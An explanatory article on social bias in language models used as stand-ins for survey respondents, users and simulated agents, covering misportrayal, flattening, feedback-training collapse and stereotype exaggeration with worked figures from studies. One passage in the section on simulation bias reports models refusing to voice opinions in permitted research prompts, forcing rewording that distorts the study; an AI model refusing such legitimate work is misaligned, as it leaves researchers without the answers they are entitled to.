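# Social bias in language models that stand in for people

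## Language models as stand-ins for people, and what counts as bias in them

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a vast body of writing, much of it from the internet, to predict which word comes next, and most then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. Because the training text includes much of what people have written about themselves and each other, a model can write as a particular sort of person might. Since the early 2020s, social scientists, pollsters and companies have used that ability to fill in surveys, try out products and test software without recruiting anyone. The appeal is mostly practical. Ku, Liu and colleagues note in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) that survey response rates have fallen for decades while the cost of each completed interview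 has risen.

Such answers may misrepresent some groups more than others. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found them especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults, among others. Deciding what counts as misrepresentation takes care, though, because a model that voices a prejudice may be accurately reporting the views of the people it stands in for.

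### How a model answers as someone else

A persona prompt is the text that tells a model whom to play. It can be as short as "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man", an example from *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Below it, the researcher puts a survey question, such as whether you agree that officials don't care what people like you think, with options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

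The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Suppose it gives "agree" 55%, "strongly agree" 25%, "disagree" 18% and "strongly disagree" 2%. The software draws one of these at random, in those proportions, as the answer. If the researcher repeats the question a thousand times, about 550 of the answers will be "agree". If the first line describes a 70-year-old white woman instead, the probabilities change. The probabilities for a 40-year-old Hispanic man reflect whatever associations the model learned in training between that description and those answers, and the program never consults a real person who fits it.

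A model prompted in this way is a synthetic respondent, and a set of them, usually with the same mix of ages, sexes and races as some real population, is a synthetic sample or silicon sample. Building one involves choices beyond the persona. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four: which model to use, how much demographic information to supply, how to present the rating scales, and what temperature to set. Temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely continuation. At zero it nearly always picks the most likely one, so the thousand answers above would all be "agree".

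Persona prompts have grown much longer than one line. Working with a 2024 election survey in Taiwan, Ku and colleagues gave the model each real respondent's demographic profile and answers to 28 questions, and the new questions to answer, along with the share of the whole population choosing each option. Other researchers leave the group label out and imply it through a name or a place. Anthis and colleagues point out that Americans who read a name common among African Americans tend to assume that its bearer is poorer, so changing the name changes more than the implied race. Researchers can also drop the role-play and ask the model to predict, as an outside expert, how people of some description would respond.

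### The founding claim

The idea that such answers could serve as social science data goes back largely to *Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2023), which studied GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. Argyle and colleagues proposed that GPT-3 had absorbed the differing outlooks of many groups, and that a suitable description of a person would draw out the matching outlook. They called this property algorithmic fidelity. Critics of language models had tended instead to treat racism or sexism in them as uniform across all their output.

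To test it, they took real respondents from the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, and from "Pigeonholing Partisans", a survey about how Americans see the supporters of each party. They turned each person's background into a short first-person self-description, had GPT-3 continue it, and compared the pooled answers with the human ones, group by group. In their most demanding study, they gave the model eleven of a person's survey answers and had it supply a twelfth. They then compared how strongly answers were associated in the simulated and real data, using Cramér's V, a statistic that runs from 0 (two answers are unrelated) to 1 (one answer fully determines the other). The values should be about the same in both.

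The patterns mostly matched, which is why the paper started a field. They did not match for pure independents, people who lean toward neither party and whose political self-descriptions give a model little information. The authors also wrote that they "do not evaluate correspondence at the individual level", so their results don't rule out a sample that has the right proportion of Republicans favouring a policy but attributes that view to the wrong Republicans.

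Ku and colleagues ran the individual test on much newer language models. Always guessing the most common answer to each question would have been right 46.6% of the time, and a conventional statistical model given only the demographic facts was right 47.0% of the time. The best language model, given demographics and the 28 earlier answers, reached 52.1%, while a statistical model trained on about 960 people from the same survey reached 58.3%. In these data, then, age, sex and other demographic facts barely help to predict what any one person thinks. A model given a one-line persona has to fill in nearly everything from what it associates with the group.

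### Four uses

Synthetic samples remain the most direct use. In market research, the software firm PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive had models write free-text reactions to personal-care products, then converted each reaction into a rating by its similarity to reference statements. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) reports that across 57 product surveys with 9,300 human responses, the method reproduced people's ranking of the products at about 90% of the consistency that people show when asked twice. That is impressive for a company choosing between products, but the figure covers the sample as a whole. A company that wanted to know what older or poorer customers prefer would need a separate check.

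A digital twin is a synthetic respondent built from data about one real person and meant to answer as that person would. Park and colleagues made 1,052 of them from long interviews with Americans. The polling company Gallup has since begun a similar project with Simile, a firm founded by Stanford researchers who pioneered the method. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter describe interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel, starting in autumn 2025. Each twin uses its person's interview and earlier survey answers to predict how that person would answer a new question.

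Software developers use language models to simulate users. Many companies now want to test AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as changing a booking, and having a second model play the customer is cheaper than hiring people to do it. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users ask more questions than real users and are more polite. *UXAgent* (2025) describes a system that sends simulated visitors with varied personas through a website to find design flaws. Its developers intend it for a trial run before a study with human participants and say it should not replace those participants.

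The remaining use is the generative agent-based model, in which many agents driven by a language model interact in a shared setting. An early example, which *UXAgent* also describes, was a simulated town of 25 agents, each with its own persona. Other simulations imitate hospitals, labour markets or cryptocurrency trading. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines such a simulation as an environment, a set of agents and a set of rules. Each agent *i* is a function *fᵢ*: (*m*, *s*) ↦ *a*, which takes an incoming message *m* and the current state of the world *s* and returns an action *a*. The rules turn that action into a new state, and may also turn it into a message for another agent. A poor action therefore becomes part of what other agents respond to, unlike a poor answer in a synthetic survey sample, which affects only its own row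 of the data.

### Bias in the simulation and bias in the people

Anthis and colleagues define simulation bias as systematic inaccuracy in representing particular social groups, and they exclude any prejudice that the simulated people really hold. For example, a simulation of what the English think of the French is wrong only if it misstates English opinion, even though that opinion may well be wrong about the French. Most writing about AI instead calls a model biased if it treats or describes some group unfairly, and the remedy is to make it stop. That definition works badly for models that stand in for people, because an accurate model has to reproduce the prejudices those people hold.

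By this definition, a faithful simulation must express a prejudice as often as the people it simulates do. Suppose 30% of English respondents tell a pollster that the French are rude. A simulation in which 60% say so overstates the prejudice of the English. One in which 5% say so is more pleasant to read, but it is also biased, because it hides a prejudice that a researcher may have wanted to measure.

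Removing bias from a model, in the everyday sense, can therefore make it a worse simulator. Developers train their assistants to avoid stereotypes, so a model asked to play a set of chief executives might return as many women as men. Anthis and colleagues note that 90% of executives at Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US by revenue, were men in 2024. Pharmacists, by contrast, used to be mostly male but are now 60% female in the US, so a model that relied on the old stereotype would be wrong, and a push toward balance would make it more accurate. Researchers need outside facts about each occupation to tell whether the adjustment helps or harms the simulation. Refusals also do harm, because when a model declines to voice an offensive opinion, the researcher has to reword the prompt until it complies, and the rewording may change what is being studied. Anthis and colleagues therefore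 ask researchers to state in every study whether the bias they discuss raises accuracy, lowers it, or has no clear effect.

The distinction seems right but is hard to apply, because it requires knowing what people really think. Survey respondents shift their answers toward what sounds acceptable, which is called social desirability bias, and Anthis and colleagues concede that this makes the truth hard to establish. If 30% of the English admit to the view and 45% hold it, a simulation that returns 30% has reproduced what people tell pollsters. That is the correct target if the simulation replaces a poll, but probably not if it is meant to show how English landlords treat French tenants.

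Courtney Kennedy, who oversees survey methods at the Pew Research Center, also raises an objection that greater accuracy would not resolve. She says in the Center's *Q&A* that the point of polling is to ask real people about their views, and that this would still be true even if AI came to imitate their answers more closely.

### Three ways to get a group wrong

A simulation can get wrong a group's average answer, the spread of answers within the group, or the group's distance from other groups. Suchecki and Florès similarly distinguish a shift that a given model applies to all its answers, a loss of variety, and differences between personas that are too large or too small. The invented figures below are for a question about trust in the police, put to equal numbers of women and men and answered on a scale from 0 to 10. "Spread" is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a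 person's answer from the group's average.

| | Women's average | Men's average | Spread within each group | Average of everyone | Share of variation that gender explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 6 | 5 | 2 | 5.5 | 6% |
| Wrong average | 8 | 7 | 2 | 7.5 | 6% |
| Too little spread | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 50% |
| Too much distance | 7.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 50% |

Pollsters call the overall result, before any breakdown, the topline. Here, only the wrong average shows up in the topline. With too little spread, which researchers call flattening, the simulated women are nearly identical to one another, but both groups' averages are still exactly right. With too much distance between the groups, women come out 1.5 points too high and men 1.5 points too low, so the errors cancel. An accurate topline is therefore weak evidence that a simulation has any particular group right.

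The last column is the variance between the groups divided by the total variance. For the real people that is 0.25 / (0.25 + 4), or about 6%, so knowing someone's gender tells you little about their trust in the police. Both faulty simulations in the lower rows raise the figure to 50%, one by shrinking the differences among women and among men, the other by widening the gap between women and men. This is called over-determination, which means that group membership explains more of the variation in the simulated answers than in the real ones. You can't tell from the percentage alone which fault caused it.

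Language models and conventional statistical models can both predict answers that vary less than people's real answers. Ku and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the predicted answers by that of the real ones across their whole sample, so a ratio below 1 means lost variety. Their three language models averaged between 0.67 and 0.85, and the conventional statistical model, trained on real respondents, scored 0.72. Some of the loss apparently comes from predicting people's answers from limited information, regardless of the kind of model.

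### Calibration and validation

Calibration means adjusting a simulation, or the estimates drawn from it, to agree with human data. Ku and colleagues did it inside the prompt, by telling the model how the population as a whole had answered. A researcher can also do it afterwards: if the simulated average is 7.5 and a real survey gives 5.5, subtract two points from everybody. (*Lost in Simulation* uses "miscalibration" for the fault that such adjusting is meant to cure, simulated results that do not reliably predict what real users do.)

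Validation means testing whether a simulation is accurate enough for its intended use, so the same simulation can pass for one purpose and fail for another. In Gallup's project, for example, Marlar and Ritter report that the twins' answers were close enough to the panel's, for the general population and for questions near the interview topics, to justify continuing the project. But Gallup will not use the twins for its published population estimates, and it still has to test, among other things, how well they reproduce patterns across demographic subgroups. The human data used for validation need to be separate from the data used for calibration, because some of the agreement with the calibration data comes from the calibration itself.

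Subtracting two points fully corrects the "wrong average" row of the table. It doesn't help the row with too much distance, where the topline already matches the survey. To notice or correct that error, a researcher needs real answers from women and men separately. For small or hard-to-reach groups, the simulation was often supposed to make collecting such answers unnecessary.

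## Why training on text would distort groups

Real answers from each group would matter less if a model's errors were small and random. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, argue that the way developers train language models leads to two errors. The first, which they call misportrayal, is that answers for a group will resemble what outsiders say about it more than what its members say. The second is that the simulated members will be too much alike. They expected newer models to make both errors for as long as developers keep training on online text in the usual way. Their argument for misportrayal holds up well. The simulated members are in fact too much alike, but the paper's argument for why doesn't hold up, at least as stated, and the sameness probably has other causes.

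### Who writes the text that names a group

People rarely state their race, gender or disability when they write online. A blind woman who posts a recipe or complains about her landlord has no reason to mention that she is blind, so a model trained on her words does not learn to associate them with blindness. The phrase "a blind person" appears where blindness is relevant, such as in news stories, novels and advice to relatives, and sighted people write much of that text. A persona prompt containing the phrase therefore draws mostly on text about blind people, and only partly on text by them.

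Wang and colleagues think outsiders are at least as likely as members to have written text about a group, but they don't count authors, and the share written by outsiders must differ from group to group. They suggest that the problem is worst for groups that outsiders discuss often, such as non-binary people and people with impaired vision. It may also affect white Americans, since they seldom mention being white because they take it as the norm.

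A made-up example gives a sense of the size of the error. Suppose outsiders write 70% of the texts that name a group, and 60% of those texts ascribe a certain view to it. Members write the other 30%, and 30% of members hold the view. A model that has learned this text perfectly will express the view in

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%

of its answers, when the right figure is 30%. In general, if *w* is the outsiders' share of the text, *o* the rate at which they ascribe the view and *m* the rate at which members hold it, the error is *w*(*o* − *m*), here 21 percentage points. It disappears if outsiders describe the group accurately. It does not shrink as models improve, because a better model of the text only gets closer to 51%. And the answer always falls somewhere between *m* and *o*, so this mechanism can't make a simulated group more of a caricature than outsiders' own descriptions of it.

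The calculation assumes that the model cannot tell the two kinds of author apart, which is too strong. Text that begins "I have been blind since birth" comes mostly from blind people, so a first-person self-description, like those Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, should lower *w*. A name might do the same, since authors sign their names far more often than they state their race. Wang and colleagues found that names common among Black Americans often brought answers closer to those of Black respondents than the label "a Black person" did. This result gives the mechanism some support, but it is not a clean test because names also hint at class.

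The example also assumes that members who write online think like members who don't. Wang and colleagues point to cultures that favour speech over writing, and to the 37% of the world's population who had never used the internet, according to a United Nations agency in 2021. Suppose half of a group's members write online, and 40% of those writers hold the view, compared with 20% of the other members. The true figure is still 30%, but a model trained only on members' own text would give an estimate of 40%. Knowing who wrote each text would therefore remove only part of the error. The rest is hard to measure because the members who don't write online left no text to compare with.

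### Whether the training objective flattens groups

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Developers minimise its cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. Wang and colleagues argue that this rewards the model for producing the likelier text, so that minority views within a group drop out. The experiences of Black women, for example, would disappear into those of women in general.

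This confuses the best single guess with the best set of probabilities. Suppose that 70% of the relevant texts continue with "agree" and 30% with "disagree", and that the model gives "agree" a probability of *q*. Its average loss is

*L*(*q*) = −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, where 0.7/*q* = 0.3/(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 0.7. A model that flattened the group by setting *q* to 0.99 would have a loss of 1.39. The loss grows without limit as *q* approaches 1, because the model then assigns almost no probability to something that happens 30% of the time. Cross-entropy therefore penalises flattening. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise describes pretraining as producing a model whose distribution matches that of the text.

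Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, turn this into a theorem. They measure sameness by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt agree. For the 70–30 split it is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and for the flattened model it is 0.98. If *C*(*p*) is the collision probability of the real answers and *C*(*q*) that of the model's, then

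|*C*(*p*) − *C*(*q*)| ≤ √KL(*p*‖*q*),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. As that excess goes to zero, any flattening must go with it. The bound is loose, though: an excess of only 0.01 still allows the two collision probabilities to differ by 0.1. Collision probability is also blind to a wrong average, since a model that turned the 70–30 split into 30–70 would score exactly the same.

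A model trained on limited data never quite reaches the minimum. Skobelev and colleagues show that random error from small samples always pushes the model towards sameness, while its starting point can push it in either direction. If a model simply copied the split in the texts it had seen, its collision probability would average 0.62 with ten texts and 0.79 with two, instead of 0.58. Small groups, about which there is little text, might therefore lose more of their variety than large ones. That would partly support Wang and colleagues' conclusion, but the cause would be a shortage of text, not the loss function.

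Skobelev and colleagues also fine-tuned four small models on real answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question. Before fine-tuning, three of the models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as real members of the same group, at the median. After about 3,000 survey answers, the median for all four models was within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Fine-tuning minimises the same cross-entropy loss as the original training, so the loss seems unlikely to have made the models flat. With very little data, however, the model that started closest to the human level got worse, rising to 2.2 times that level on one survey before it recovered.

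### What happens after pretraining

A more plausible cause is the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which the models in that experiment had already gone through. This training usually has two parts. In instruction tuning, the model learns from example conversations, still by cross-entropy. If those conversations all have the same helpful voice, even a model that matches them perfectly will have a narrower range of voices than the text of the internet. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to give answers a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Some developers have an AI system do the comparing.

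To keep the model from drifting too far, developers add a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour, with a strength *β*. The best possible result under this scheme has a known form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / *β*).

Suppose two answers start out equally likely and 60% of raters prefer answer A. Under the standard model of such comparisons, A's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With *β* = 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, matching the raters. With *β* = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that, in general, this training greatly over-represents the majority's preference. Collecting more ratings does not help, because the distortion is in the optimum of the training objective.

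Even a strong penalty can preserve an existing imbalance. With *β* = 1, a model that starts at 99% for one answer stays at 99% when raters are evenly split, and an answer it never gave stays at zero however much raters like it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse and reports it in two small models. Raters may add to the problem. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that raters favour conventional answers even when the alternative is equally correct. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward itself, and notes that it persists even when developers tune the training carefully.

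Early signs that feedback training contributes to the flattening appear in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses. It mentions that feedback training made GPT-4's stated probabilities less reliable and that models trained this way expressed a narrow range of political views. How much of the flattening feedback training accounts for is less clear. In the most direct test, *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) compared five pairs of small models from that period. One model in each pair had received feedback training and the other had not, or one had received one more round of it than the other.

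In one task, Murthy and colleagues had simulated people name the colour they associated with a word, twice. A thousand random draws from one set of probabilities will differ from each other without amounting to a thousand different people, so they compared how much individuals differed from each other with how much each individual's two answers differed. Real people scored 15.8 on this measure and no model came near it, but feedback training lowered the models' scores by only about 0.5. In the other task, which asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, feedback training cut the estimated chance that the simulated population held more than one concept of a word by about 8 percentage points. Among real people, that chance was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians.

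Feedback training reduces variety, but it seems to explain little of the shortfall in the colour task. The experiment can't show whether the rest comes from pretraining or from instruction tuning. Nearly all the comparison models were instruction-tuned, and Murthy and colleagues left out the one that wasn't, the pretrained Llama 2, because it gave so many unusable answers.

More recent evidence is also mixed. Using Taiwanese election data, Ku and colleagues tested three newer models after removing their tendency to refuse requests. The spread of answers, as a fraction of the real spread, rose from 0.85 to 0.90 in OpenAI's gpt-oss, but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and from 0.67 to 0.45 in Google's Gemma 3. Removing refusals doesn't undo all of the feedback training, but the result is evidence against any simple rule that safety training narrows opinion.

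Researchers can also cause flattening by setting the temperature below 1. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, a 70–30 split becomes 84–16, so even a perfect model would look flat. At a temperature of 2, it becomes 60–40. Raising the temperature is a poor remedy for a flat model because it makes every unlikely continuation more common, including nonsense. Wang and colleagues stopped at 1.4, where GPT-4 became incoherent. Murthy and colleagues got more variety from putting unrelated or scrambled Wikipedia sentences before the question than from persona prompts, which suggests that much of the added variety was noise.

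### Exaggerating what sets a group apart

Wang and colleagues noticed that the models' answers differed more between identities than the answers of outsiders imitating those identities did. A mixture of members' and outsiders' views can't produce a larger gap than the outsiders' views alone, so something besides outsiders' text must also be widening it.

Economists have a theory of human stereotypes that would do it. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, start from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's idea that people judge by what is representative. A trait *t* is representative of a group *G* to the extent that it is more common there than in a comparison group −*G*:

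*R* = Pr(*t* | *G*) / Pr(*t* | −*G*).

People remember representative traits more easily, so they overestimate how common those traits are. In one version of the theory, the judged share of each trait is its true share multiplied by *R* to the power *θ*, rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%. The number *θ* is the strength of the distortion, and the judgment is accurate when *θ* is zero.

Bordalo and colleagues give the example of the belief that people in Florida are old. The first three columns of figures below come from their paper, which uses the 2010 US census, and the last two apply their formula with two illustrative values of *θ*.

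| Age | Florida | US | Ratio *R* | Judged share, *θ* = 1 | Judged share, *θ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 24.0% | 26.9% | 0.89 | 21.0% | 15.0% |
| 20–44 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 0.94 | 29.3% | 23.5% |
| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.4% | 1.02 | 27.1% | 25.5% |
| 65 and over | 17.4% | 13.1% | 1.33 | 22.6% | 36.0% |

The over-65s are the smallest of the four groups in Florida, but they have the highest ratio, so a strong enough distortion makes them seem the largest. The stereotype has what Bordalo and colleagues call a kernel of truth, since Florida's population is older than the country's. When one group tends to score higher than another across a scale, the theory predicts that people will overestimate the higher average and underestimate the lower one. The evidence that people do this is stronger for age and politics than for race and gender, where many studies find that beliefs are roughly accurate.

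Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, tested the theory on six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. They asked each model where the Republican and Democratic parties stood on ten issues from the American National Election Studies, and compared its answers with where supporters of each party placed themselves. On health insurance, where 1 means a government plan and 7 means private insurance, Republicans placed themselves at 4.9 on average and Democrats at 3.1. When survey respondents were asked to place the parties, they put the Republicans at 5.1 and the Democrats at 2.9. GPT-3.5 put them at 6.9 and 2.3.

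Jeoung and colleagues measure the exaggeration with a number *γ*, which is the amount by which a judgment overshoots a party's true average, divided by the true gap between the parties. Across the ten issues, *γ* averaged 0.44 for human judges and between 0.59 and 1.66 for the models, but it varied so much from issue to issue that the models at the lower end may be no worse than people. The exaggeration is also more certain than its proposed cause, representativeness. The statistic meant to detect representativeness was negative for GPT-4 and Llama 2 on Republican positions, contrary to the theory.

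The test is also limited here because the models described parties instead of playing voters. A party's platform may really be more extreme than its average supporter, so some of the apparent exaggeration could be correct. The comparison with human judges is fair because they answered the same question, but the test does not show that a model told to be a Republican exaggerates by the same amount. Feedback training may also contribute to this error. In a small comparison, the pretrained and feedback-trained versions of Llama 2 gave the same answer 40% of the time, and when they differed, the feedback-trained version tended to exaggerate Republican positions more.

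### What newer training could remove

These causes predict different errors, so a researcher who knows which error a simulation makes can narrow down the reasons for it.

| Cause | Error to expect | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders write about the group | Average too close to outsiders' view | Training data whose authors are known members |
| Some members never write online | Average too close to that of members who do | New data from the people who are missing |
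| Little text about the group | Usually too little spread | More data |
| Feedback training | Too little spread, around the answer raters prefer | Training methods that preserve variety |
| Temperature below 1 | Too little spread | A temperature of 1 |
| Overweighting of distinctive traits | Too much distance between groups | Unclear; warning the model in the prompt helped in most of Jeoung and colleagues' tests |

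Several papers on feedback training propose fixes. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* reports more varied output from a modified objective, and *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* proposes a method meant to make the model's answers match the split in raters' preferences. Such methods would help with flattening, but they would leave outsiders' text about a group in the training data. Matching the raters also doesn't ensure that the model matches a group, because the share of raters who prefer an answer may differ from the share of Black women, or of Republicans, who would give it.

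Fine-tuning on survey answers looks more promising, because it replaces text about a group with answers from its members and can correct the average as well as the spread. Wang and colleagues say their claims apply only to the usual training on online text, not to data that link what people say to who they are. But fine-tuning needs real answers from each group, and Skobelev and colleagues evaluated it only where at least 60 people from a group had answered a question. It is not yet known whether it works for groups that surveys barely reach.

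## Written answers compared with those of group members

Wang and colleagues tested their predictions of misportrayal and flattening on short written answers. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. For each of 16 identities, 100 members of the group answered as themselves, and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The outsiders' answers were needed to test whether a model errs towards outsiders' views, because members' answers alone could show only that it is wrong.

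The identities covered three races, three genders, four combinations of race and gender, three generations, and people with impaired vision, with attention deficit disorder or with no disability. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a small version of Meta's Llama 2, and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, a small open model whose makers had removed moralising answers from its training data. The answers date from July and August 2023, and developers have long since replaced all four models. Each model wrote 100 answers to each question for each identity, after being told to speak from the perspective of, for example, "a Black woman living in America".

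One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society today. Two others asked for views on political topics such as immigration or gun regulation. For each set of identities, Wang and colleagues used a large election survey to pick the topics on which those groups differ most. The remaining questions put to people were annotation tasks, labelling work that researchers pay for when they build datasets. Participants judged whether messages were offensive, or rewrote gloomy sentences to sound more positive.

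### Six measures of similarity

How similar two paragraphs are depends on what you compare, so Wang and colleagues used six measures. Two of them count shared words and word pairs. The Jaccard distance between two texts is one minus the fraction of their distinct words or word pairs that appear in both. For single words, "I face many barriers" and "I face no barriers" share three of five, so their distance is 0.4. "I face many barriers" and "Life is hard" share none, so their distance is 1, although they mean nearly the same thing.

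Two more measures are meant to capture meaning. A program called Sentence-BERT turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. For both words and embeddings, the researchers calculated the average distance from a model's answer to all 100 answers from a human group, and the distance to the closest one.

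The last two measures use ratings from 1 to 5 of qualities such as how challenging an answer makes life sound. People rated their own answers, and GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers. One measure compares average ratings. The other is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change in ratings needed to turn one set into the other. If half of a group's answers are rated 1 and half are rated 5, a model whose answers are all rated 3 matches the group's average but has a Wasserstein distance of 2.

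### Where the models resembled outsiders

Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons for the question about life in America and 48 for the two political questions together. The table shows how many of these comparisons had a model's answers closer to the outsiders' answers than to the members', by a statistically significant margin. A dash means that Wang and colleagues did not single out the identity on that question.

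| Identity | Life in America (of 24) | Political topics (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Member of Generation Z | – | 27 |
| Woman | – | 26 |

Only people with impaired vision and non-binary people appear in most comparisons on both kinds of question. One of GPT-4's answers about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, suggests what went wrong. It mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person imagining blindness might well write that, but a blind person's opinion of immigration policy need not involve pictures.

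On the annotation tasks, the models' answers barely changed with the identity they were given, and group members' answers barely differed from outsiders'. Because group membership made so little difference to these tasks, the results are not evidence that the models represent groups well. They are still useful to anyone who only wants a model to label text.

The counts are weaker evidence than they look, because all 24 comparisons for an identity reuse the same 200 human answers. Most of the measures also fail to separate how closely the model's answers resemble a group's from how much the answers vary. Suppose members' answers are 2 and 8, outsiders' answers are 4 and 6, and the model always answers 5. All three average 5, but the model is 3 points from every member and 1 point from every outsider. If outsiders' imitations vary less than members' own answers, which seems likely, a model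 whose answers vary little will seem to match the outsiders' views even when it doesn't.

Of the six measures, only the comparison of average ratings avoids this problem. It supplies 4 of the 24 comparisons, so the other measures could contribute at most 20 to any count. The count of 23 for White people must therefore include at least three comparisons of averages, which makes it hard to dismiss. The counts of 18 and 16 could in principle come entirely from the other measures.

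Some participants also seem to have had a chatbot write their answers. One of the researchers read eight of the sets of answers about life in America and marked those that looked machine-written. These made up 8 in 100 answers from outsiders imitating women and none from women themselves. For non-binary people, they made up 6 in 100 imitations and 2 in 100 answers from members. Machine-written imitations would tend to resemble a model's answers, and even a few could have a large effect on measures that use only the closest human answer. Among men, the bias would run the other way, because the members were the ones who appeared to use chatbots. Wang and colleagues found no reliable way to filter these answers out and left them in.

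Even a real tilt towards outsiders may be small. In many cases, the members' and outsiders' answers did not differ significantly, and when two sets of answers are nearly the same, a model can be only slightly closer to one of them. The clearest differences between members' and outsiders' answers were for Black people and Black women, who are not among the identities in the table. Statistical significance doesn't measure the size of the error. The distance between embeddings has no natural unit, so it can't be converted into the percentage of blind people whose opinion the model gets wrong. To find that percentage, researchers have to ask people a question with fixed answers and count the responses.

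Overall, the experiment supports misportrayal for a few identities and not as a general rule, which is roughly what the theory implies.

### Which groups come out most alike

The result on flattening was much more consistent. Wang and colleagues measured variety by the share of unusual words and word pairs, the average distance between embeddings, the embeddings' total variance, and how many of the five ratings occurred at least once. For every identity, all four models' answers were less varied than people's on nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five ratings. Wizard Vicuna Uncensored's answers were also flat, which fits the earlier evidence that training a model to be inoffensive accounts for only part of the problem.

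Disagreements within the group are often missing from the models' answers. When asked about being non-binary, the models tended to write about the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. One real participant explained that they use both "he" and "they", and another wrote about disputes over who counts as non-binary.

Flattening is a greater concern if it affects some groups more than others. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, tested whether it does. They had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 texts of about 30 words each, including stories, biographies and social media profiles, about men and women from four racial or ethnic groups. They measured how similar the texts about each group were to one another. Texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans, by 0.33, 0.31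 and 0.18 standard deviations respectively. Lee and colleagues call this pattern homogeneity bias. Psychologists have found that people also tend to see lower-status groups as more uniform.

The model wrote about hardship more often when the subject belonged to a minority. The two most similar stories about African American men both open with "In a world divided by prejudice". But shared topics don't fully explain the similarity, because the minority texts were also more alike when Lee and colleagues looked only at texts about hardship, or only at texts about other topics.

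Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.037 standard deviations, and the result depended on the method. With the embedding method the researchers chose in advance, there was no difference between White men and White women. With some other methods, the texts about White women were more alike, and with two others, the texts about White men were. The direction of the gender difference also varied by method for Asian Americans. The racial differences appeared with all seven methods. The published margins of error are probably too narrow, because the analysis treats about 13 million pairs of texts as separate observations although they come from only 52,000 texts. This matters a good deal for a difference as small as 0.037, though little for one of 0.33.

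Lee and colleagues had no human texts to compare with, so they could show that the model gave some groups less variety than others, but not that real people differ less in this respect. An audit with newer models supplies the comparison. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, asked 126 Americans six questions, such as "Please describe your average day". In 2025 they put the same questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, with persona prompts matching each participant. These are the scores for variety when the prompt mentioned only race:

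| Group | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.684 | 1.917 |
| African American or Black | 1.388 | 1.878 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1.190 | 1.974 |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.101 | 1.905 |

The formula printed in the paper can't produce averages much above 1, so the scores must be on some other scale, and only their order is reliable. Real people's answers varied by about the same amount in every group, while the models' answers varied far more for White personas than for any other group. Some sameness was unavoidable because every simulated member of a group had the same prompt, but this was equally true of the White personas. When the prompt also gave age, gender, occupation and other facts, the overall score rose from 1.621 to 1.713, still below the human score of 1.910.

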